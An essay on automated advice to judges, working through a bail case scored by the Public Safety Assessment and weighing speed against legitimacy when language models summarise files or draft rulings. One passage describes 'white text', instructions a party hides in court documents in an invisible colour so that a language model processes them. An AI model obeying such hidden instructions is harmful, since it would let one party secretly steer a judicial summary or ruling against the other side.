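# Speed and legitimacy when automated tools advise judges

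## What automated tools tell judges, and what is at stake

Courts in several countries now give judges automated advice, meaning any computer output that reaches a judge before a decision. It may be an estimate of a defendant's chance of rearrest, a proposed bail order, a summary of a case file or a draft judgment. Researchers have studied risk assessment instruments most closely. These are formulas that use facts about a defendant to estimate the chance of rearrest or of missing court. Language models, AI systems that produce text, came into court work only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A human judge still makes the order but may now do less of the work that leads up to it, and lawyers, judges and researchers disagree about whether that is an improvement.

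### One bail decision

An invented but ordinary case shows when a judge gets this advice. Police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. At his first appearance hearing, a judge must set the terms of his release until the case ends. The main choice is between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which he must deposit with the court before he is released.

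*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the information a judge has at such a hearing. The judge always has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes adds how long the man has lived in the county and whether he has work or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes adds something about the arrest or his record. The law directs the judge, before giving the order, to consider the risk that he will miss court, the risk that he will commit a new crime, and his ties to the community.

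Now suppose that staff in the clerk's office looked up the man's record before the hearing and put a printout in front of the judge. It shows his age and criminal history, three risk scores computed from them, and a recommendation of cash bail. The judge may accept the recommendation, modify it or ignore it. Everything else in the room is as it was. (Nor does the order settle whether he sleeps at home: as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out, the choice between signature bond and cash bail does not conclusively determine release.)

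*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where the judge makes this first decision alone, with no hearing and nobody speaking for either side. The judge logs into an online system and reads the charges, an officer's statement of a paragraph or two, and whatever criminal history the judge chooses to look up. In some cases the system also displays the scores and the recommendation. The advice then makes up a much larger share of what the judge knows than it does in Dane County, because the judge has so little else to read.

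### Four kinds of advice

The Dane County printout contains several kinds of automated advice, and each replaces a different part of the judge's work. The list of convictions and missed court dates is information that the judge would otherwise have to search for in the record systems, and it leaves every inference to the judge. A summary of a long file is also information, but it is less neutral because a person or program has chosen what to leave out.

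Automated tools can give judges a score, a recommendation or a draft ruling. Judges deciding bail have always had to guess who will come back to court, and a risk assessment instrument makes that guess by formula and reports it as a score. A recommendation, such as "release without bail", also includes a judgment about how much risk is too much and what the court should do about it. Drafts do not appear on bail printouts. When a language model writes the ruling, the judge no longer composes the reasons, and so loses one chance to notice when they do not support the result.

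These overlap in practice. Imai and colleagues observe that a sufficiently high score often works as a recommendation to intervene, even where nobody has written one down. The obvious safeguard is for the judge to redo the work, by reading the file behind the summary or making a forecast before looking at the score, but then the tool saves little time.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The printout comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed for American pretrial courts. *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), published under the foundation's earlier name, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, describes how researchers used a database of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions to pick the nine factors that best predicted trouble before trial. (*Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in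 New Mexico* says the tool was built from about 750,000 cases.) The factors are age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history, and do not include race, ethnicity or geography.

For all the talk of artificial intelligence, the method is old. The developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, and rounded them to whole numbers for easy scoring, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research. What remains is addition. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, set out the points, and for the man in Dane County they come to this:

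| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **no flag** |

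The other five factors (a violent current charge, a felony conviction, a violent conviction, an older missed court date, an earlier sentence to incarceration) add no points in his case. A table then converts the totals, which can reach 7 for missing court and 13 for a new arrest, into two scores from 1 to 6. The violence measure produces only a flag, which appears at 4 points.

The outcomes are defined more narrowly than their names suggest. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, says that "new criminal arrest" includes arrests by citation or summons and does not require a conviction. The score therefore estimates what police will do as well as what the defendant will do. Its predictive accuracy is also modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, that found values between 0.64 and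 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

So far the printout contains two numbers and no flag. The recommendation comes from a separate table, the Decision-Making Framework, and each jurisdiction draws up its own. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the version used during the Dane County trial recommends a signature bond if both scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. The man has a 5 for new arrest, so the recommendation is cash bail. If police had arrested him after his twenty-third birthday, he would have had two fewer points and a score of 4, and the table would have recommended a signature bond.

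Someone in the county chose 5 as the score at which a person should have to pay; that threshold does not follow from the 1.5 million cases. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) explain that local stakeholders such as the court, prosecutors and public defenders agree on what each combination of scores should lead to, and that their choices usually reflect policy goals, local statutes and the services available. These choices differ from place to place. A leaflet from Fresno County, California, uses the example of a defendant who scores 5 and 6, for whom the release level is pretrial services, while Dane County's table would have recommended cash bail.

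The treatment of serious charges shows the value choice most plainly. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* concedes that a person with a clean record arrested for a first-degree violent offence scores very low on the PSA, because the formula mostly counts the person's history. Many officials find that result intolerable, so New Jersey's framework recommends "no release" on a murder charge whatever the scores, and Dane County's went straight to cash bail for several serious violent offences. There may be good reasons for both rules, but they concern the seriousness of the charge and public confidence, not predicted risk. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against such automatic increases and would leave these cases to the judge.

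APPR also disputes the step from a high score to cash bail. It leaves money bail out of every sample table in its guide, arguing that adequately designed studies do not show that bail improves court attendance or public safety. This is a serious objection to the Dane County rule, because a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene and does not measure whether bail would change that outcome. APPR also prefers the term "presumptive" conditions to "recommendation", meaning a starting point from which the judge can depart. The change of term makes little difference on a sheet of paper that reads "cash bail", and researchers mostly still use "recommendation".

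Anyone can check a PSA score. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate it by hand, to avoid mistakes, but makes them print the result for each of the nine factors. The points are public, so a defence lawyer can quickly redo the sum. COMPAS, a rival tool sold by the company Equivant, cannot be checked this way because the company publishes little about how it works, though outside researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, made COMPAS widely known when it found the tool biased against Black defendants. The company answered that its scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both claims can be true, because the journalists compared error rates and the company compared the accuracy of the predictions. Critics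 make a similar complaint about the police and court data behind the PSA, but they can at least point to the factor and the number of points they object to.

### A language model in the same case

Suppose instead that the judge asks a language model to summarise the shoplifting file or draft the ruling. The model takes in the whole file and the judge's instruction, not a list of nine inputs, and produces the words it predicts are most likely to come next. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales that these words need not be the most accurate answer. If the file records that the man missed his court date because he was in hospital, and the summary omits this, the judge sees a fluent paragraph with no visible gap and can find the omission only by reading the file. Unlike a nine-factor sum,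 a language model is also open to manipulation through "white text", which the same guidance warns about. This is text in which a party hides instructions in a document, using a colour that no human reader can see but a model can process.

English judges disagree about how often the models err. The October 2025 guidance cautions that wrong answers are not infrequent, lists summarising as a potentially useful task, and advises against using the tools for legal research or analysis. Six months later Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, told Scottish judges that the sceptics' predictions about invented cases had largely proved wrong. His lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), gives no error rates. The models have improved quickly, and a 2025 warning about public chatbots may already be too harsh. But even a far more accurate model would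 make value choices less openly than the PSA does. Local officials adopted the table that sets out the PSA's value choice, and anyone can argue with it, whereas no committee has voted on the value choice in a draft ruling, which is spread through what the text stresses and leaves out.

### Efficiency and two senses of legitimacy

The case for all these tools starts with efficiency, which is the number of decisions of a given quality that a court makes per unit of time and money. That time should include how long people wait for a decision. If the man in Dane County gets his hearing on Monday instead of Thursday, and the decision is as good, the court has become more efficient even if the judge spends just as long on his case.

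Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. A court's decision has normative legitimacy if it deserves obedience, given who made it and how. It has perceived legitimacy if the parties and the public in fact regard it as fair and binding.

A court can become more efficient while losing normative legitimacy. Imagine a judge who signs every recommendation from an automated tool without reading it and finishes the morning's cases by ten o'clock, with outcomes that are on average no worse than before. One defendant had missed a court date, and his lawyer had a hospital letter explaining why, but nobody considered it. Many people would say the court wronged him even if cash bail was the right order.

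He may never find out. If the judge nodded at the right moments and thanked his lawyer, he may go away satisfied. Perceived legitimacy is then high even though normative legitimacy is low. The reverse also happens. A judge may read everything, hear both sides, and set cash bail for her own reasons, and the man's family may still see the printout and conclude that a computer decided.

Vos draws on both senses. He holds that justice depends as much on people's confidence in the system as on precise outcomes. His impression, for which he cites no survey, is that younger people do not share older people's hostility to machine decisions. But he does not treat acceptance as enough. He argues that because a final judicial decision is a person's last chance to assert their rights, people should give up the right to a human decision only with fully informed consent and after legislation.

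### Present use, and the dispute over it

As of 2026, the PSA is an ordinary part of American pretrial practice. According to APPR's *Implementing the PSA*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, as have many counties and cities elsewhere. More elaborate machine learning is rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In England and Wales, judges may use language models for summaries and administrative tasks, provided they read the underlying documents themselves. Vos also mentions in passing that AI is used extensively to inform judges in China, Brazil and Argentina, but he does not describe the systems.

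There are three competing views on what courts should do with such tools. The first is that courts should use automated advice to decide faster, because delay and inconsistency harm the people waiting. The second is that judges should keep deliberating slowly, weighing the evidence, arguments and law themselves, and that courts should accept the delay. The third is that the pace should depend on the case, with routine matters handled quickly and cases involving liberty or a contested point of law handled slowly.

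They disagree about the purpose of the judge's time. If hearing, weighing and writing are only ways of reaching a good result, nothing of value is lost when a tool reaches the same result sooner. But if they are part of what entitles a court to bind people, a judge who skips them gives up some of that entitlement, however good the result. Those who would vary the pace think the answer differs between a parking fine and a prison sentence, so they must also say who decides which cases can move faster.

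## The case for deciding faster with automated advice

People who want courts to use automated advice for speed argue first that slow deliberation harms those waiting for their cases to be heard. When a judge spends another afternoon on one file, everyone behind it in the queue waits another afternoon, and nobody in the courtroom speaks for them. Judges don't record this harm in their judgments.

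### Delay as an injustice

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone who faces a criminal charge or a civil dispute the right to a fair and public hearing "within a reasonable time" before independent and impartial judges. The European Court of Human Rights has never defined a reasonable time as a fixed number of months. In *Frydlender v France* (2000), it looked at how complex the case was, how the applicant and the authorities had behaved, and what was at stake for the applicant. It also held that states must organise their legal systems so that courts can meet the requirement, which means a government cannot excuse delay simply by citing a shortage of judges.

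Courts can fall far behind even in rich countries. In England and Wales, the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). Some of these cases are recent, so waiting times are a better measure of delay. The ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that in the last three months of 2025, the median defendant who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury had waited 48.9 weeks from the case's arrival at the Crown Court, up from 27.1 weeks in the same months of 2019. By the end of 2025, 21,002 cases had been open for a year or more.

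Some defendants spend that time in prison. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) puts the remand population at 15,921 on 30 September 2026, down from 17,701 in June 2025 but far above the 9,145 of June 2019. The total includes people convicted but not yet sentenced. In December 2025, 10,835 of the 16,520 people on remand had not yet had a trial, according to *Everything is after sentencing* (2026), a report on remand prisoners. Courts reach detained defendants somewhat sooner, after a median of 10.3 weeks across all types of case, compared with 13.0 weeks for those on bail, but defendants who are acquitted cannot get back the time they spent in prison.

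Detention can also change the verdict. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied Philadelphia and Miami, where bail judges are assigned largely by chance. They compared defendants assigned to lenient judges with similar defendants assigned to strict ones. Among people whose release depended on which judge they got, release lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. It also made them more likely to hold a regular job later. A likely explanation is that someone in jail on a minor charge can often get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for a trial. If so, a slow court does not even give that person careful deliberation, because they plead guilty before anyone has weighed the evidence.

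Someone with a small claim loses less, but the wait is long for the sum at stake. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* gives a median of 41 weeks from the start of a small claim to its trial in April to June 2026, and a mean of 48.5. A woman whose builder took £800 and never came back would have to keep the receipts, keep her witness available and take a day off work most of a year later, and at some point it would make sense to give up.

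Backlogs like these have already led to proposals for automated drafting. Dima (2026), in *Dosarele din instanțe ar putea aștepta peste patru ani până la repartizare*, describes a Romanian institute's report on courts with about 1.46 million pending cases. The institute warns that by the end of 2030 a new case could wait 52 months just to be assigned to a judge, and its 19 remedies include using AI to draft judgments. Yet the institute also describes a simpler cause of the delays, which is that new cases rose by 22.5% between 2021 and 2025 while the number of serving judges fell from 4,590 to 4,319. It estimates that filling the vacant posts could cut the wait to two months.

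The English figures raise a similar doubt. Half of all completed Crown Court cases, including guilty pleas, needed about an hour of hearings or less. Courts had to reschedule 26% of the trials listed for late 2025, most often because they had booked more than they could hear, but also because defendants did not turn up or prosecutors were not ready. Risk scores and summaries would not have made those defendants turn up. The government has now dropped another quick remedy, trials by a judge without a jury. The Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, expects other reforms to reduce the backlog, according to Lithgow (2026), in *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*.

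Article 6 obliges a state to shorten the wait, but automated advice can shorten only the part that comes from a judge's reading, weighing and writing. That part looks small in the Crown Court. It is probably larger where a judge decides alone on paper and then has to write up the result.

### People who never get a decision

Waiting lists leave out everyone who never started a case. Vos estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, including quarrels with a utility company or over an eBay purchase. County courts gave about 1.2 million judgments in 2025, and few of those involved weighing evidence. The Law Gazette reports that 94% of the 368,000 judgments in April to June 2026 were default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant does not respond, and that only 12,000 claims went to trial. Many of the other disputants presumably settled or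 stopped caring, and nobody knows how many wanted a judge and could not afford one. Still, without machine assistance, a person with a small claim would often realistically get no decision.

In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Vos, 2026), a speech at the Old Bailey, Vos builds his case on this gap by comparing the present with 1873, when Parliament set up the current civil courts. Justice then served people with money in a population of some 23 million, whereas 60 million people now expect it to be open equally to the poorest of them. He concludes that the fundamentals of justice today are "speedy, efficient and cost-effective outcomes". A court cannot spend as much on a £50 dispute as on one worth millions, and he thinks most people would accept a rougher answer in the smaller case. He points out that eBay promises to settle its users' disputes free within 48 hours and claims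 to resolve 60 million a year. He argues that the courts should pay attention if millions of people are content with that.

The eBay comparison is useful but limited. The 60 million figure is the company's own, and a buyer who loses on eBay can still go to court. eBay also can't evict anyone or send bailiffs. The comparison shows that people will accept a quick decision on small sums when they have another way to pursue their claim.

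By April 2026 Vos was telling Scottish judges that "basic economics will dictate" that machines inform or direct routine decisions. He expects programs to become as reliable as judges in many ordinary cases. He thinks the parties will at first have to agree to use them, but that agreement will become automatic as people notice how much quicker and cheaper they are. His best example is compensation for personal injury. Once it is clear who must pay, the judge sets a sum by comparing the injury with those in earlier cases, which Vos regards as largely mechanical for a program with access to every recent award. Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, has also recommended that courts consider algorithms for this work. In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), given in Durham, Vos suggested that a claimant might well prefer an AI's figure now to waiting two years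 for a similar, perhaps identical, figure from a judge.

There is also pressure from the other side of the counter. People without lawyers now ask a chatbot to turn a pile of documents into an arguable claim, and it costs them nothing. Vos expects many more claims as a result, since the price of lawyers used to keep the numbers down. A court that refuses similar tools will then face a longer queue with the same number of judges. (The same forecast is awkward for anyone who promises that automation will clear the backlog, because new claims may use up whatever time it saves.)

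All of this explains why courts will probably use more automated advice, but much less of it explains why they should. Vos recognises this difference. In Durham he asked how to resist the economic and time pressures towards machine-made decisions, and in Scotland he warned that courts under pressure may not consider whether such decisions suit the type of case. He would also keep human judges for final decisions unless people knowingly agree otherwise. His argument is strongest where the sum is small, the method of calculation is settled and the claimant would otherwise get nothing, and none of these conditions applies to bail.

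### Differences between judges

The argument about consistency applies to bail and does not depend on queues. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) examined American asylum decisions from the early 2000s. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Because the court did not sort cases by their merits before assigning them, stronger and weaker claims should have been spread fairly evenly among the judges, so differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

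Both judges may have listened carefully and given reasons that read well. Someone who read only one judge's files might find nothing wrong. The unfairness appears only when the two judges' files are compared, and an applicant never sees the other judge's files. The same problem exists among the bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Dobbie and colleagues could measure the effect of release only because judges in the same court treated similar defendants differently.

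Winter (2022) uses this to argue for AI in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*. He says a tool should be compared with the judges it would assist or replace, whereas critics tend to compare it with perfection. If the tool treats people more equally than those judges do, he thinks society "may even be obligated to adopt it".

Winter accepts that formulas can discriminate. He separates direct discrimination, which treats a person worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A formula that does not use race as an input cannot discriminate directly by race, but it can easily do so indirectly if it uses a postcode or credit rating that reflects past discrimination. As evidence that a formula can still do better than judges, Winter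 cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues on past New York bail cases, in which an algorithm reduced predicted crime and racial disparities at the same time.

He also passes on legal scholar Cass Sunstein's explanation of why judges did worse in that comparison, which is that they gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk defendants on minor charges as safe and low-risk defendants on serious charges as dangerous. The PSA counters this habit by stressing a person's history, but the special rules for serious charges in New Jersey and Dane County bring it back. Whether the judges were making a mistake therefore depends on what bail is for. If the only aim is to predict missed hearings and new arrests, they were. If a court may also consider how the release of a murder suspect would look to the public, some of the apparent error is a policy that the formula leaves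 out.

Winter would answer that people should argue about that policy openly. He expects AI to give politicians what he calls transparency of options. With a tested formula, they can see roughly how many more people a court could release at the same crime rate, or how much crime it could prevent at the same rate of detention, and choose between them. They can't make that comparison when each judge applies a private threshold. This seems to me the best part of his case, but it supports publishing a threshold and debating it, which a court could do without deciding cases any faster. Winter sees a greater danger in the more distant future, when he thinks a shift of power from human judges to advanced AI could undermine judicial independence.

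### Judging a decision by its result

The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should evaluate a program by its output, even if someone objects that it cannot judge because it understands nothing. He reasoned that if a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, we should use it whether or not we call it intelligent, and that the same applies to a program that writes judicial opinions well enough.

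He used "well enough" to mean persuasively enough. His test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and several average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel assesses the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. When the task is judging, the panel assesses how well each opinion persuades it. On this view, average is the right standard because a litigant has no right to the best judge in the country and usually does not get one.

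Persuasion is an attractive measure because hard cases have no known right answer to check against, but it has a serious flaw. In Durham, Vos mentioned experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions across a range of case types. Such a program could pass Volokh's test with an opinion for the landlord, or just as easily with one for the tenant. The panel would learn that the program writes well, but not whether its reasons had anything to do with the result.

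Human judges may also give reasons that differ from what influenced them, as one experiment suggests. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. Four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and how well precedent supported the decision under appeal. The sympathetic defendant did better, while precedent made no detectable difference. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed law and policy, not the defendant's character.

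Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. The researchers then tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like human judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist, the legal term for a judge who applies the rule regardless of who benefits.

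The formalism seen in GPT-4o persisted in a newer model. For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a different problem, which state's law should govern a claim after a car accident. An earlier experiment had put this question to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached what the researchers counted as the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

This is an impressive result for anyone worried about the Miami asylum court. A judge who follows the law no matter who is asking comes close to what equal treatment means. But I would not generalize the result far beyond the laboratory. Each experiment rests on one case, with the facts settled and the relevant law supplied, while a judge at a first appearance has an officer's account and a few minutes of argument. The 52% also combines judges who misread the law with judges who may have understood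 what it required but preferred a fairer result. Only the first group clearly needs correcting. In sentencing, there may be no correct outcome to score, because the law deliberately leaves room for choice.

### When a uniform decision is wrong

Uniformity is also dangerous because a tool can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose that a group of judges and a tool each decide 10% of cases wrongly. If each judge errs in a different way, the judges' mistakes fall on many kinds of defendants, while the tool's may all fall on one kind, such as those who missed a court date because they were in hospital. The error rate for that group could be close to 100% even though the tool's overall rate is the same as the judges', and a different judge would make no difference if that judge used the same tool.

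The advocates have two good replies. First, human mistakes are less scattered than the example assumes. If Sunstein is right about the current charge, judges who have never met share the same error, and Winter expects such biases in every jurisdiction. Second, a uniform mistake is easier to repair. Anyone who thinks it absurd that one birthday could change the Dane County recommendation can cite the two points for age or the threshold of 5, and the county can change its threshold for every future defendant at once. Nobody could have done that for the Colombians in Miami, because the rule that separated the two judges was never written down.

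A mistake can be corrected only after somebody notices it. When two judges decide similar cases differently, the loser can show an appeal court the difference. If every judge follows the same tool, the decisions agree and there is no difference to show. If the tool uses a public formula, a defence lawyer can still find the mistake by doing the calculation. This is much harder with a language model, and Vos expects it to become increasingly difficult to check how machines reach their decisions, even where people can track the outcomes.

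A perfectly formalist judge creates another problem, because the law itself may be bad. Vos fears that the law would develop less well if machines made every decision. Courts often discover that a precedent is bad because a judge strains to avoid it, and the resulting appeal gives a higher court the chance to change it. A model that always applied the precedent correctly would give the higher court fewer such chances, and people harmed by the rule would lose quickly and consistently until someone else questioned it.

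## The case for slow human deliberation and reasons

People who defend slow deliberation think a court owes the parties more than a correct result. They argue that the parties have a right to be heard by someone who must respond to them, that judges must give reasons, that a person must answer for the decision, and that the law changes through hard cases. Some of these arguments show only that a human should decide, which she might do in two minutes, while others show that she needs time.

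### The right to be heard

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that adjudication differs from other ways of making decisions because an institution guarantees the people affected a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. In his view, the need for an impartial judge follows from that guarantee. Impartiality alone does not make a court, since people also expect it from a baseball umpire or a cattle judge at an agricultural fair. The cattle judge may let the farmers argue for their animals, but listening to them is not part of the job.

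The guarantee requires the judge to listen to each party's arguments and reach a decision that can be rationally defended. A political campaigner can also offer reasoned arguments, but nobody has to listen. We do not condemn a voter who falls asleep in front of the television as we would a judge who sleeps through counsel's speech. Two farmers who swap potatoes for onions need no justification except that both wanted the trade, and an election result stands because most people voted for it. A party in court has no vote and cannot refuse the outcome. She takes part in the decision only by arguing, so the proceeding becomes a farce if the decision is not even presented as rational.

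A judge who signs every recommendation without reading it comes close to Fuller's sleeping judge. The PSA's nine factors don't include hospital letters, so a lawyer who submits one can affect the order only if the judge reads it. Under this argument, a judge can still use the score. She gives the defendant a proper hearing if she also reads the letter and is willing to change the order because of it.

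A language model is a harder case because it can read the letter and write a paragraph answering it. If participation means only that arguments can alter the output, a model might provide it, perhaps better than a tired judge at the end of a long list. Defenders of human judges must also argue that being heard means being understood by someone, and Fuller's definition does not establish that. But if machines can write equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions, as in the experiments Vos mentioned in Durham, a polite paragraph about the letter is weak evidence that the letter affected the decision.

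Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, applies a similar idea to courts as institutions. She argues that courts face crises of both efficiency and contestation, and recalls the newspaper headline that called British judges "Enemies of the people" after the *Miller* case on leaving the European Union. In her view, automation cannot solve these crises because judicial power requires meaningful participation and decisions that people can contest. That is plausible, but *Miller* also shows that participation can achieve little, since the headline appeared even though the judges had heard full argument and given long reasons.

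The participation argument has less force where the parties would have no hearing anyway. In the four Utah counties where a judge sets release terms alone, nobody speaks for either side. By Fuller's definition, that is not adjudication, whether or not the judge sees a PSA score. Someone who cares about participation should therefore object to the missing hearing before objecting to the PSA.

Fuller also thought some problems do not suit a hearing. He called them polycentric, meaning that each part of the answer changes all the others, as a pull on one strand of a spider's web shifts the tension everywhere. In one of his examples, a court holds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. The other crossings on the line may be just like it, and building underpasses at all of them could kill more people in construction accidents than it would save. The court cannot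 properly take this into account because the case before it concerns one crossing and one injured person.

Choosing a bail threshold is a similar problem. A judge who decides that a score of 5 is too risky should, to be consistent, treat every defendant with a 5 the same way. The effects of doing so on the jail and on pretrial services will not come up at one defendant's hearing. Fuller's account therefore gives some support for having local officials set the threshold outside the courtroom, as long as a defendant can still argue that his case is different.

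### What a reason commits a judge to

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the American law professor Frederick Schauer (2009) explains that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. When a Californian court ruled against a parent whose son had suffocated under a sand pile, its reason covered sand piles in general.

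When a court gives a reason, people expect it to follow that reason in later cases. Schauer compares this to a promise, since others plan around what the court has said. A later court can point to a relevant difference, but whoever wants to depart from the reason has to explain why. Courts sometimes give reasons they are not willing to follow elsewhere, and lawyers call such decisions unprincipled. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that kept homes from buyers because of their race, reasoning that enforcement turned private discrimination into an act of the state. But it was not willing to apply the same reason to every will, contract or trespass claim that a court enforces.

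Suppose the judge in Dane County announces that she is setting cash bail because the man missed a court date last year. The next defendant who missed one can expect the same order, unless his lawyer shows that he was in hospital and so the reason does not apply. If she says instead that the man's score is 5, she commits herself even more strictly, because the table gives the same recommendation to everyone with a 5. For consistency, then, Schauer's point favours the tool. But a defendant has fewer grounds for contesting a score. He can check the addition or challenge the threshold, but proof that he was in hospital would leave his score at 5, because he still missed the date.

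A draft by a language model creates a different difficulty. The model may produce other reasons next week, and nobody expects software to be bound by them, so only a court can commit to applying the draft's reasons in later cases. A judge who signs the draft without considering how far its reasons extend may commit her court to a rule that nobody there chose. Schauer notes that courts sometimes deliberately keep their reasons narrow because they cannot foresee the facts of later cases. A model asked for a persuasive judgment may well give the broadest reason available.

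Some legal theorists deny that precedents create rules. According to *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must assume that the earlier court struck that balance correctly. This is a narrower commitment than a rule, but it makes the judge's deliberation more important. If she only signed a draft, there may have been no weighing of reasons for a later court to respect.

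### The legal duty to explain

European law requires judges to give reasons for their decisions. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, traces this duty to Article 6 of the European Convention, which also requires a hearing within a reasonable time. Judges must answer only the arguments that could affect the outcome. The European Court of Human Rights has found violations where judges said nothing about crucial evidence or gave contradictory reasons. Most civil law countries also write the duty into their own law, while common law countries have no general duty to give reasons.

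Hendrickx identifies three purposes for giving reasons. Reasons make a decision transparent, so the parties can understand it and decide whether to appeal. They make judges accountable, because judges who are not elected must justify their power in another way. They also support the court's legitimacy by showing that law, not personal bias, guided the result.

A good machine draft could do much of this without any deliberation by the judge. Hendrickx explains that the European duty to give reasons is formal, so a judgment must contain reasons, but they need not be correct. A model that lists the main arguments and answers each one might meet that standard more reliably than an overworked judge. Her account of legitimacy also depends heavily on how society perceives the courts, and a clear, courteous judgment may improve that perception whoever wrote it. The duty therefore gives the parties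 an explanation, but it does not guarantee that the judge thought the case through.

Hendrickx does not think judges should avoid the tools altogether. A judge could submit her own reasoning to a language model and ask for criticism. Hendrickx gives the example of an American appeal judge who asked ChatGPT in 2024 what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, a question that mattered in a robbery case. Using a model this way adds to the judge's deliberation and probably to the time she spends on the case.

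### Rulings that carry no reasons

Courts already make many decisions without giving reasons, which is a difficulty for the view that every decision needs them. Schauer observes that American trial judges give no reasons for the overwhelming majority of their rulings on motions. They just say "overruled" or "motion denied", because explaining every ruling would bring a trial to a standstill. Juries give no reasons either. Even appeal courts now explain less than they used to. Between 1986 and 2008, appeals filed in the federal appeals courts rose by 110%, while the number of judges rose by 15%. The courts coped partly by deciding easy cases on the spot, or in short opinions that set no precedent. Schauer finds it hard to fault this practice, since he sees no evidence that judges use it to be lazy.

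Courts were leaving out reasons to save time long before they had language models, so a missing explanation cannot by itself make a decision illegitimate. This weakens the complaint against the PSA, because judges often give only one sentence of explanation, or none, for a bail order at a first appearance.

But Schauer separates giving reasons from having them. A judge who says "overruled" normally has a reason and could state it if a lawyer pressed her. When a judge has an automated recommendation in front of her and says only "cash bail", she may have weighed the defendant's record or copied the recommendation, and nobody else in the courtroom can tell which. A judge could always copy the prosecutor's request too, but the defence had heard that request and could answer it. This leaves a modest requirement that the judge be able to give a reason of her own if asked. Meeting it takes almost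 no time in the courtroom, though she has to have thought about the case first.

### Reasons written after the decision

A judge might set cash bail because the defendant irritated her, then cite a missed court date as her reason. The missed date is a proper legal ground and may be enough to support the order, but she found it to justify a decision she had already made.

According to Schauer, the American Legal Realists, a group of twentieth-century lawyers and scholars, thought judges routinely see the outcome they prefer almost at once and then search for legal support. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes the Realist view of precedent in the same way, with judges picking the earlier cases that justify a result they already want. It adds that the Realists were mainly describing what judges do, not recommending it. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment, whose written reasons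 left out the defendant's character, fit this description.

A judge's reasons often do not report how the decision came about, which is a serious problem for anyone who objects to a machine's reasons on that ground. Schauer thinks that treating an opinion as such a report exaggerates the importance of candour. Defenders of reasons should probably give up the ideal of reasons as a report. They can keep Schauer's point about commitment, since a published reason guides later cases whatever the judge was privately thinking, just as a promise holds even if the person who made it had a selfish motive.

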